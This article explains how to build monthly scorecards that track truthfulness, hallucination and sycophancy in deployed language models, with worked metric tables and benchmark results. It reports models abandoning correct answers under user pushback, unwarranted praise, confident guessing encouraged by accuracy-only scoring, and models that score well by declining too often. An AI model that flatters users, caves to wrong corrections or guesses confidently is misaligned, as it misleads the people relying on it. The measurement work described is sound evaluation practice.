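# Monthly health scorecards for deployed language models: tracking truthfulness, hallucination and sycophancy

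## What a model health scorecard is and why released models need one

A model health scorecard is a recurring report, often monthly, on the behaviour of a deployed language model. Each row shows one measure's current value, its target, its value from the previous period, and a status flag that shows whether somebody needs to act. Operations teams have long kept tables like this for server outages and late deliveries. The format is harder to apply to a language model because people first have to agree on what counts as a bad answer.

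The scorecard tracks truthfulness, hallucination and sycophancy. Truthfulness is the extent to which a model's statements match the facts. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that the model presents as fact, such as an invented court case or a clause that is not in the contract it was given. A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful, since a model that declines every question never hallucinates. Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, for instance by abandoning a correct answer as soon as the user objects. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model sycophantic.

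Testers often measure such things with a benchmark, a standard set of questions with a fixed scoring method. A scorecard team may also write its own questions, which form a fixed test set if the team asks the model the same ones every period. Few teams can read thousands of answers by hand each month, so a judge does most of the labelling. A judge is a language model or trained classifier that labels another model's answers as right, wrong or declined.

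### One row, column by column

Suppose a company runs an assistant and asks it the same 1,000 factual questions each month. In October the assistant gets 600 right and 250 wrong, and declines to answer 150. In November it gets 620 right and 280 wrong, and declines 100. One row of the November scorecard might contain the following entries (the target and limit are invented).

| Column | Entry for November |
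|---|---|
| Metric and definition | Wrong-answer share: wrong answers divided by all questions asked, fixed test set of 1,000 questions |
| Target | 25% or lower (limit: 30%) |
| Current value | 28.0% (95% interval: 25.2% to 30.8%) |
| Previous value | 25.0% |
| Change | +3.0 percentage points (worse) |
| Flag | Amber |
| Owner | The assistant's quality lead |
| Action | Read the newly wrong answers and report the likely cause by 10 December |

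The definition needs to be exact because small differences in wording change the figure. If the company divided wrong answers by questions attempted, leaving out the 100 the assistant declined, November's figure would be 280 out of 900, or 31.1%. That is above the limit, so the same answers would get a red flag.

The target is the level the metric should meet. The limit is a worse level at which action is required. Under the simplest colour rule, a metric is green if it meets its target, amber if it misses the target but stays within the limit, and red if it has passed the limit.

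The current value comes with an interval because the 1,000 questions are only a sample of what people might ask. For a share *p* measured on *n* questions, the usual approximation to a 95% interval is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). With *p* = 0.28 and *n* = 1,000, the margin is 2.8 percentage points, so November's true share could plausibly be anywhere from just above the target to a little beyond the limit.

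Teams often can't fill in the previous value by copying last month's figure, because it is only useful if they measured it in the same way as the current one. This can mean testing the old model again. OpenAI's system cards, which report a model's tests and risks, show how scores can differ. In the May 2026 card, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.925 on a test of requests for help with violent crime. The card for the August update, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives the same model 0.901 on the category of the same name. OpenAI warns there that its graders, datasets and policies change, and that readers should not generally compare scores across cards.

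The change column is a subtraction, with a note on which direction is worse. The last two columns, owner and action, distinguish a scorecard from a set of test results. The owner is the one person who has to explain the number, and the action is what that person will do and by when. For a green row, the action can be "None".

### Why behaviour changes after release

Drift is a change in a model's behaviour over time, whatever its cause. The most obvious cause is retraining. Developers build a model's abilities in pre-training, a long and expensive first phase that they do not repeat for a given model. They then shape its behaviour through fine-tuning, which is further, much cheaper training. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* explains that developers fine-tune models regularly.

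An update meant to improve one behaviour can coincide with changes in others. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model to improve its responses to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares that version with the one of 15 August. On a deliberately difficult mental health test, the share of acceptable responses rose from 0.273 to 0.926. On SimpleQA, a benchmark of about four thousand short factual questions, accuracy fell from 0.46 to 0.44 and the hallucination rate rose from 0.49 to 0.52. A team that tracked only the mental health results would have missed these smaller changes.

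Behaviour can also change while the model stays the same. Most products put a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message, and adding a line that asks for brief answers may remove the caveats that kept those answers accurate. Many assistants retrieve documents before they reply, so an outdated price list produces wrong prices. The provider can also change how it serves the model, including how much computation each answer gets, which requests go to a smaller model and which filters are applied. The users can change too. If a tax assistant's customers shift from accountants to first-time filers, they will ask different questions, and the error rate in real conversations can change even though the software hasn't.

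Developers who build on someone else's model can protect themselves against some of this by choosing a dated version, or snapshot, which the provider promises not to change. The provider can switch any other name to a new model at any time. In August 2026, the name GPT-5.6 Sol referred to two models, because OpenAI gave ChatGPT's ordinary chats a new version and left the July version running in its coding tool Codex. With a snapshot the model stays the same, but the documents, the system prompt and the users can still change.

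### The prime-number test of 2023

The best-known study of drift also shows how drift can be misread. In *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models then behind ChatGPT. In the first version of the paper, one task was to say whether each of 500 numbers was prime. GPT-4 was right 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, figures that Scientific American repeated in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

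All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "composite" (not prime) would score zero, without either doing any arithmetic. AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, pointed this out and tested both versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, and the June version called almost all of them composite. The newsletter concluded that both versions were guessing and that only the favoured guess had changed.

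Chen and colleagues then revised the paper, mixing 500 primes with 500 composites. GPT-4's accuracy now fell from 84.0% to 51.1% by June. The June figure is close to the 50% a model would get by always answering "composite", and their breakdown of the answers shows that GPT-4 gave that answer in about 99% of cases. Its June score on the primes alone works out at 2.4%, the same as in the first version of the paper, so the higher overall score came from the change in the test, not from any improvement in the model.

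The March result is harder to explain. If GPT-4 again got 97.6% of the primes right, a total of 84.0% implies that it got about 70% of the composites right, far more than the newsletter found. The difference is probably due to the choice of composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all those between 1,000 and 20,000, and roughly four in five of these are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The newsletter excluded every number with a factor below 30. A model that identifies the easy composites and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on the first set and badly on the second. The same two snapshots therefore show a fall of 95 points, 33 points or almost none, depending on which numbers are tested.

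The models' behavior still changed. The prompt told them to reason step by step, and GPT-4's replies averaged 638 characters in March but only 3.9 in June, little more than a "yes" or "no". The instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy by 24.4 points in March and made practically no difference in June. GPT-3.5's accuracy moved in the opposite direction from GPT-4's, rising from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The newsletter AI as Normal Technology separates capability, what a model can do under some prompt, from behaviour, what it does under a particular one. It saw no evidence that GPT-4 had lost capability, which seems right based on this test. As the newsletter concedes, this is limited comfort to users, because a product built around the old behaviour breaks whether or not the model has lost capability. A scorecard should therefore name each metric after the behaviour it measures. For example, an accurate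 name for the first test would have been "share of primes identified" rather than "mathematical ability".

### Public relatives of the scorecard

In May 2025, OpenAI opened a web page of test results that came close to a scorecard. OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers four types of test: requests for disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), hallucinations, and conflicts between instructions from different sources. OpenAI ran both hallucination tests, SimpleQA and PersonQA (a set of questions about people), without web access. At launch, SimpleQA hallucination rates ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 across models, according to eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is 'Making AI Models More'*.

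System cards describe a model at launch, whereas OpenAI said the hub would let it share metrics "on an ongoing basis". OpenAI promised to update the hub periodically, and Wiggers (2025) reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* that these updates would come with major model updates. This is a looser commitment than a monthly schedule. The hub has no sycophancy test. It also has no targets or flags, so readers can compare models' scores but can't tell whether OpenAI considers them good enough.

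OpenAI has since moved this kind of reporting to a newer site, *Deployment safety*, though it does not appear to have announced the older hub's retirement. OpenAI (2025) still listed the older hub among its transparency measures in an October paper, and a third-party tutorial, *OpenAI Safety Evaluations Hub*, describes test sets that the launch version lacked, which suggests the hub was revised at least once. By June 2026, however, OpenAI's main safety page directed readers to a "deployment safety hub", according to captures by ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to company policy pages. The newer site has results for deployed models up to at least 29 October 2026.

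The August 2026 card on that site is closer to a scorecard than the hub was. OpenAI compares GPT-5.5 Instant, its May and June updates and the new August models, and states which differences are statistically significant. It also reports regressions, such as a fall in the share of acceptable messages in simulated conversations about self-harm, from 0.967 for the June update to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI saw no matching increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on live traffic, and said it would investigate the discrepancy. On hallucination, a judge with web access found roughly 60% fewer factual errors than in GPT-5.5 Instant on three sets of difficult prompts. The card still has no targets or flags, and OpenAI published it for a model release rather than on a monthly schedule.

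Common Sense Media, a child-safety organisation, set its own 95% safety threshold when it tested ChatGPT before and after OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August 2026. The product missed the threshold in three of five key harm categories, according to Mint's *Is ChatGPT safe for teens?* (2026). Engadget's *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* reported that, among prompts psychiatrists judged to need a crisis response, the share that received a hotline number fell from 33% to 23%.

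OpenAI objected that much of the testing may have finished before parental controls were fully active, according to the L.A. Times article *ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds* (2026). This objection applies more directly to the missing alerts to parents than to the missing hotline numbers. But ChatGPT also received new underlying models that August, and an outside tester cannot easily tell which change was responsible.

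Almost nothing is public about the monthly reports that organisations keep for themselves. OpenAI has said that it uses the hub's tests internally as part of its deployment decisions and that it continues to monitor models after launch. It has not published the thresholds it applies or how often anyone reviews the results. The figures it releases regularly cover other matters, such as the half-yearly counts of government data requests and child-safety reports in OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*. OpenAI's *Research and releases* mentions plans for recurring reports on community safety. No major developer seems to have published an internal behaviour scorecard with targets, flags and owners, so the row above follows general reporting practice rather than any company's known template.

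## Measuring truthfulness and hallucination

People use the word "hallucination" for three different failures. A model may give a wrong answer from memory, such as the wrong year for a treaty. It may summarise a report and add a figure that the report does not contain. Or it may write a page-long answer that is mostly true but includes two false statements. Testers check the first kind against a reference answer, the second against the supplied document, and the third against web search results. A model that does well on one of these tests can do badly on another, so a scorecard with a single "hallucination" row is hard to interpret.

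### Wrong answers from memory

The tester writes short questions that each have one correct answer and gives them to the model with web search switched off. A judge compares each reply with the reference answer and labels it, and the tester calculates a score from the label counts.

TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021, was an early and influential test of truthfulness. Its 817 questions cover topics that some people hold false beliefs about, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The best model they tested answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text. TruthfulQA therefore measured whether a model repeats popular myths, which is only one part of truthfulness.

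The test is now mostly of historical interest. Its questions and answers have been public for five years, so recent models have very likely trained on them. Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja also showed in 2025 that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version about 80% of the time with the question hidden. A high score is therefore weak evidence that an assistant knows obscure facts or admits when it doesn't.

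OpenAI's SimpleQA tests whether models know obscure facts. Some of its reference answers were wrong and some of its questions overlapped, so Google researchers published a cleaned set of 1,000 questions, SimpleQA Verified, in September 2025. The main score is an F-score, the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on all questions and its accuracy on the questions it attempted, which stays close to the lower of the two. When the cleaned set was released, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 55.6 out of 100.

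AA-Omniscience puts more weight on whether a model declines questions it cannot answer correctly. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched it in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automated agent running on GPT-5 drew questions from authoritative publications and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones. For example, it changed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law into one about a Privy Council case from 2020. To make sure the questions were hard enough, the agent also tried them on models from several laboratories. The questions cover 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis warns against comparing its scores with those from the original 6,000.

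The model under test gets no documents or tools. The prompt requests only the answer and states that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. The judge chooses one of AA-Omniscience's four labels, which include one for partly right answers. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" is partly right, "28.0" is wrong, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as declined.

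The judge's instructions also cover less obvious cases. If the reference answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" counts as wrong. If the model says it doesn't know and then names two candidates, one of them correct, the reply counts as declined. A company that writes its own test should settle such cases before the first month of testing, because changing the rules later could change the scores even if the model stayed the same.

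Artificial Analysis keeps most of the questions private so that developers can't train on them, but publishes a smaller set. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that net scores (right answers minus wrong ones) on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models, so a company can run the public set and get a fair estimate of a model's overall score. It can't learn much about a single topic this way. Jackson and colleagues considered the original public set of 600 questions too small to assess individual topics.

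A model's ranking can vary by topic, though. At launch, xAI's Grok 4 Fast ranked seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources come from the US and the UK. A company whose assistant answers questions about German tax law needs to write its own test.

### Five scores from the same answers

Let *R* be the number of right answers, *W* the number of wrong ones, *D* the number of questions the model declined, and *N* = *R* + *W* + *D* the total. The assistant's counts for *R*, *W* and *D* were 600, 250 and 150 in October, and 620, 280 and 100 in November. Testers commonly report one or more of the following scores.

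| Score | Formula | October | November | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *R* / *N* | 60.0% | 62.0% | Better |
| Wrong-answer share | *W* / *N* | 25.0% | 28.0% | Worse |
| Guess rate | *W* / (*N* − *R*) | 62.5% | 73.7% | Worse |
| Accuracy when attempted | *R* / (*R* + *W*) | 70.6% | 68.9% | Worse |
| Net score | 100 × (*R* − *W*) / *N* | 35 | 34 | Worse |

If the test labels some answers as partly right, those answers count towards *N*, and so towards the denominator of the guess rate, but not towards *R* or *W*.

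A manager could present these results as progress, because accuracy rose by two points and refusals fell by a third, or as cause for alarm, because the number of wrong answers rose by 12% and the guess rate rose by 11 points. Scores meant to balance gains against losses also disagree. The F-score used for SimpleQA Verified rises from 64.9 to 65.3, while the net score falls.

The measures disagree because the assistant refused 50 fewer questions. This added a net 20 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the extra attempts succeeded about 40% of the time. Accuracy rose because any additional right answers raise it. Accuracy when attempted fell because 40% is below October's 70.6%, and the net score fell because 40% is less than half.

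The guess rate can be misleading when tracked over time, because it can rise even when a model improves. Suppose that in November the assistant had learned the answers to 50 questions it used to decline, and that nothing else had changed. It would have 650 right answers, the same 250 wrong ones and 100 refusals. Its guess rate would rise from 62.5% to 71.4%, because the denominator shrinks as the model learns more. On a scorecard that showed only the guess rate, this improvement would look like a deterioration.

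Published figures add to the confusion, because "hallucination rate" has no agreed formula. Artificial Analysis uses the term for the guess rate. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the rate of hallucination is the error rate over all questions, which is the wrong-answer share. OpenAI gives SimpleQA results there for two of its small models:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guess rate (calculated) |
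|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |

gpt-5-thinking-mini has a hallucination rate of 26% by OpenAI's formula and 33% by Artificial Analysis' formula. The gap can be much wider for a model that answers more questions correctly. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly in November 2025 and had a hallucination rate of 88%. That rate applies only to the 47% of questions that the model did not get right, so it answered about 41% of all questions incorrectly. Entering 88% in a scorecard as the share of wrong answers would more than double the true figure.

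### The case for penalising wrong answers

OpenAI used the two small models to illustrate an argument that Adam Kalai and three co-authors made in a September 2025 paper. If a test counts only right answers, a wrong answer and a refusal both earn zero, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that names a random date when asked for a stranger's birthday will be right about once in 365 tries, so over thousands of such questions it will outscore a model that says it doesn't know. Most leaderboards rank models by accuracy, which gives developers a reason to build models that guess. In OpenAI's comparison, o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers.

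Kalai et al. trace the origin of hallucinations to pre-training rather than to tests. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. Spelling follows regular patterns, so spelling errors disappear as models grow, but nobody can work out a rarely mentioned birthday from patterns. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but Kalai et al. think accuracy-based tests discourage developers from doing this.

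Their remedy is to penalise confident errors more than refusals, and to tell the model the size of the penalty in advance. In the paper's version, the instructions set a confidence threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If a model has probability *p* of being right, its expected score from answering is *p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*). This is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*, so the model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the scoring is the same as the net score.

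The choice of penalty decides whether the assistant's November was better than its October.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 0% | 60 | 62 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 47.5 | 48 |
| 1 (net score) | 50% | 35 | 34 |
| 3 | 75% | −15 | −22 |

The two months score the same when the penalty for a wrong answer is two thirds of the credit for a right one. That penalty corresponds to a threshold of 40%, which is the success rate of the extra attempts. November was probably an improvement for a pub-quiz app, but it was clearly a setback for an assistant that gives dosage advice, where a wrong answer does far more harm than a right one does good.

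The main objection is that this scoring can favor models that decline too often. A model that refused every question on AA-Omniscience would get a net score of 0, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth of the 36 models they tested. The most reluctant model they tested still attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for wrong answers. A model that is right half the time would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always refuses would still score 0.

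Artificial Analysis has since made a different compromise in its Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability. It reports that accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index and one minus the guess rate makes up 5%. A model that always declines to answer would earn the whole 5% and none of the 10%.

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected in The Conversation in September 2025 that many users would leave ChatGPT for a more confident competitor if it declined even 30% of questions. Xing also expected that estimating uncertainty well would make each answer more expensive to produce. OpenAI says a model needs much less computation to judge its own confidence than to be accurate. A company can test Xing's first claim on its own product by looking at what users do after the model declines a question.

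Refusals also have a downside that a score of 0 doesn't reflect. If support staff have to handle each question the assistant declines, the company might score a refusal at −0.2 instead of 0. The two months would then tie at a penalty of 1 instead of two thirds, and November would look somewhat better than it does in the table above.

It is less certain that test scores keep developers from fixing the problem. OpenAI released gpt-5-thinking-mini despite its slightly lower accuracy, so developers can evidently resist the incentive, though they don't always do so. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a 92% guess rate at maximum effort for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out ten months after the paper. The rate fell to 51% with its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, while accuracy rose by 4 points. This suggests that a developer can cut guessing substantially without giving up right answers.

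OpenAI also argues that adding one good hallucination test achieves little while hundreds of accuracy-based tests remain. This is a much bigger problem for the industry's leaderboards than for a single company, which can choose its own main metric and penalize wrong answers from the first month.

### Guess rates in late 2026

Leading models now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis reported guess rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in late October, both at maximum effort. Effort is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Artificial Analysis lists much lower rates for Google's models at high effort, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The different effort settings may explain part of the gap, but it seems too wide for them to explain all of it.

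The guess rate leaves out every question the model got right, and Artificial Analysis picked hard questions on purpose, so a guess rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong. If *A* is accuracy and *G* is the guess rate, the net score as a fraction is *A* − *G*(1 − *A*), so any two of the three determine the third. In the table below, "about" marks a value calculated this way.

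| Model and effort | Net score | Accuracy | Guess rate | Wrong-answer share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 54 | about 59% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 48 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 46 | 68% | about 69% | about 22% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | below the top three | at most about 49% | 4% | about 2% to 4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the list but guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest guess rate but considerably lower accuracy. On 1,000 of these questions, Fable 5.1 would get about 680 right and 220 wrong, while Argon would get at most about 490 right and about 40 wrong. A company whose staff check every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, while one that sends answers straight to customers might prefer Argon.

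A model with modest knowledge can have a low guess rate, because the rate measures only what a model does when it lacks the answer. A model that knew a tenth of the answers and declined the rest would have a guess rate of zero. In September 2026, on the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest guess rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model.

OpenAI explains that small models may even have an advantage here, because a model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas one with a little has to estimate whether it can answer each question correctly. But a cautious model can still give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest guess rate when AA-Omniscience launched, 26%, and an accuracy of 16%. Jackson and colleagues' figures imply that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly.

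### Claims that the document does not support

Many deployed assistants answer from documents, for example by summarising reports or using a help page to reply to customers. The relevant measure is then whether the answer is faithful to the document, which is different from whether it is true. If an article says that a mayor resigned and the summary adds the mayor's party, that addition is unsupported even if the party is correct. If the article gives the wrong date and the summary repeats it, the summary is faithful to the article even though the date is false.

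To measure faithfulness, the tester gives the model a document and asks for a summary, or for an answer based only on that text. A judge checks each claim in the response against the document, and the response fails if any claim lacks support. The faithfulness error rate is the share of responses that fail. The tester should count refusals separately, since a refusal contains no claims and would otherwise pass.

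The software company Vectara runs a public hallucination leaderboard. According to TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information*, every model summarises the same short documents, and Vectara's own classifier then checks the summaries for information that the originals did not contain. Vectara also tracks how often each model declines to write a summary. Around its launch in August 2025, GPT-5 had an error rate of between 1.2% and 1.5%, compared with 4.2% for Claude Opus 4.1. A different classifier could produce different rates from the same summaries, so these figures are best used to compare models.

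The order was reversed on memory. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reports a guess rate of 48% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. Their successors seem to show the same split. On Vectara's test, which had a new set of documents by 2026, the blog CodingFleet put GPT-5.5 at 9.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0% that year. In Artificial Analysis' April 2026 results, Opus 4.7 had the better net score on AA-Omniscience, with 26 against 20 for GPT-5.5. The blog is a weaker source than the others, but the pattern is plausible, because a model can be good at declining questions it can't answer from memory and still add unsupported details to a summary. The memory test alone would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between these models for a document assistant.

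The faithfulness error rate rises sharply with response length, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail a whole response. If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being unsupported, a summary with 5 claims fails about 5% of the time, and one with 20 claims about 18% of the time. A new system prompt that asks for more detailed summaries can therefore triple the error rate even if the error rate per claim stays the same. The scorecard should show the average number of claims per response next to the faithfulness error rate.

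Conversely, a model can look faithful because it says very little. Copying the first two sentences of every document would give a nearly perfect score but useless summaries. Two newer tests therefore also require completeness. In a test of legal work built with the company Harvey, judges check whether a model's document meets every requirement of the task, and Artificial Analysis then gives the document no credit if it contains a material hallucination. In a test on long medical records, an answer passes if at least two of three judges find it complete and free of claims that contradict the record.

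The medical test applies a looser standard than Vectara's leaderboard. A claim that the record neither supports nor contradicts might pass the medical test but would fail on the leaderboard. A scorecard has to specify which standard of faithfulness it uses. The stricter one is usually safer for customer-facing answers, since an invented refund policy may not contradict anything in the help pages.

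### False claims in long answers

When a user asks for an overview of a disease or the history of a company, there is no single reference answer and often no source document to check against, so testers check the response claim by claim. Sewon Min and colleagues developed this approach in 2023 with FActScore, a test that checked model-written biographies against Wikipedia. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended it to open web search in 2024. A typical version has five steps.

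1. The model answers a fixed set of open questions at its normal length.
2. A language model splits each answer into separate claims. "Marie Curie, born in Warsaw, won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry" contains three.
3. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, replacing "she" with "Marie Curie", and drops claims that have nothing to do with the question.
4. A judge searches the web for each claim and labels it as supported or unsupported.
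5. The tester reports the share of claims that lack support, and often also the share of answers that contain at least one.

Automated checking of this kind is imperfect but usable. Wei and colleagues found that their system matched human labels on 72% of about 16,000 claims. They then reviewed 100 of the disagreements and judged the system correct in 76. People checking facts under time pressure also make mistakes, so agreement with a single human label understates the system's accuracy.

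In step 4, the judge may fail to find a true but obscure fact, which is common for small companies and local history. It may also find a false claim that several websites have copied from each other. A third label, for claims the judge could neither confirm nor refute, keeps those claims from inflating the error count, and a person can read a sample of them.

A model can also lower its error count by writing less. If one answer has 18 supported claims and 2 unsupported ones, and another has only 5 claims, all supported, their error shares are 10% and zero, but many readers would prefer the first. Wei and colleagues therefore choose a number *K* of supported claims that a reader might want. They again take a harmonic mean, this time of the share of the answer's claims that are supported and the share of *K* that the answer reached. With *K* = 20, the longer answer scores 0.9 and the shorter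 one 0.4. The result depends heavily on *K*, so a team should fix it in advance, based on the length of answer its users prefer.

Developers use similar methods on their own products, as OpenAI did for its August 2026 system card. The main obstacle to using them for a monthly scorecard is cost, because checking a single long answer may take dozens of searches. It may be affordable to check a few hundred answers a month, but not thousands.

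### The minimum set of rows

A scorecard for an assistant that answers questions and works with documents needs at least three rows on truthfulness and hallucination. The last column gives one way each figure could improve while the assistant became less useful.

| Row | Formula | How it could improve misleadingly |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong-answer share | Wrong answers / all questions asked | The assistant declines more questions, including ones it could answer |
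| Refusal share | Declined questions / all questions asked | The assistant guesses instead of declining |
| Faithfulness error rate | Responses with an unsupported claim / all responses that used the document | The assistant writes shorter summaries or copies text |

The first two rows belong together because each helps the reader spot a misleading improvement in the other. In the running example, the refusal share falls from 15% to 10% as the wrong-answer share rises, which shows that the assistant has become more willing to answer. If there are no partly right answers, accuracy is 100% minus both shares, and the reader can calculate the guess rate and the net score from the same figures. A team that prefers the net score as its headline can add it as a fourth row if it keeps the first two.

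The faithfulness row needs its own test documents, since the 1,000 factual questions don't measure how faithfully the assistant represents a text it is given. If the assistant often writes long answers without a source document, the scorecard should also have a row for the share of unsupported claims in those answers. A company that can't afford the searches every month could run that test quarterly and show the date of the last result.

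## Measuring sycophancy

The tests in the previous section end with the model's first answer, but users often reply by objecting, stating their own views, or asking whether they behaved well in an argument. Those tests cannot show how the model then responds, so sycophancy needs its own. It needs more than one because researchers use the word for several behaviours, and one can increase while another decreases.

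### A family of behaviours

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found no consistent definition of sycophancy. It sorts sycophantic behaviours in two ways. A model can defer to the user's position (a factual claim or an opinion) or to the user as a person with abilities and feelings. It can do either explicitly, through open agreement or praise, or implicitly, through tone, framing or omission. The table shows how many papers cover each combination (one paper can count in several cells).

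| | Position: factual claims | Position: opinions | Person: abilities and character | Person: feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 44 | 30 | 12 | 11 |
| Implicit | 11 | 16 | 1 | 5 |

The cell with 44 papers covers the most familiar case, in which a model contradicts a right answer to agree with a user's mistake. The cell with a single paper covers subtler behaviour, such as a model giving feedback on a user's work by a lower standard without disclosing it. Factual claims probably dominate because they are easy to score. The counts don't show which behaviours users meet most often. A company that picks a published sycophancy test will most likely get one about factual claims, even if its customers mainly want comments on their job applications.

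Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related topics. While 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current AI systems, the researchers agreed much less about what it is. Each rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). The reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Switching from a right to a wrong position after pushback received the highest average rating. Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while implicit deference to the user as a person averaged 0.14, close to neutral.

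If specialists differ this much, a team has to tell the judge which behaviour to count, rather than just asking it to label "sycophantic" answers.

### Pushback after a first answer

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions. Each model first answered the question, and a judge compared its answer with a reference answer. The model then received a rebuttal that argued for a wrong answer if the model had been right, or for the right answer if it had been wrong. The judge then labelled the model's new reply.

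The rebuttals came in four strengths. The weakest was a plain objection, the second added a claim of expertise, the third also gave a justification, and the strongest also included a citation with an abstract. Llama 3 8B, a small model, generated the proposed answers and citations. Half of the rebuttals followed the tested model's answer in the same conversation, and half came in a new conversation before it had answered.

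Fanous and colleagues call a switch from a right answer to a wrong one regressive and the reverse progressive, and they count both as sycophancy. By that definition, 58.2% of 15,345 usable replies were sycophantic.

| Model | All switches | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 62.5% | 53.2% | 9.3% |
| Claude Sonnet | 57.4% | 39.1% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4% |

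About three quarters of all switches improved the answer, so the pooled rate mostly measures how often a model accepts a valid correction. Gemini has the highest pooled rate and the lowest rate of harmful switches.

The last column divides by all usable replies, including those where the first answer was already wrong, so it is not a capitulation rate either. Gemini went from wrong to right in 53.2% of its replies, so at most 46.8% can have followed a right first answer. This means that Gemini changed at least 20% of its challenged right answers to wrong ones. The same calculation gives at least 25% for GPT-4o and at least 30% for Claude Sonnet. Because these are lower bounds, the true order could be different. A scorecard can avoid this problem by dividing by challenged right answers alone.

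Plain objections produced the most switches from wrong answers to right ones, while rebuttals with citations produced the most from right to wrong. A test that used only "are you sure?" could therefore miss many of the harmful switches.

Smaller details of the script can also change the result. On the algebra problems, Fanous and colleagues found more switching when the objection came before the model's answer (61.8%) than after it (56.5%), which they attributed to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) noted in *Are You Sure You're Sure?* that, at the two weakest strengths, the early objection also named a particular answer, while the late one said only that the model was wrong.

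In a test on three small open models, naming an answer in a late objection raised the share of replies that matched that answer by 14 to 50 percentage points. When both the early and late versions named an answer, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, naming an answer in the late objection raised the share of right answers the model gave up from 18.5% to 43.5%, and the share of wrong answers it corrected from 12.1% to 77.8%.

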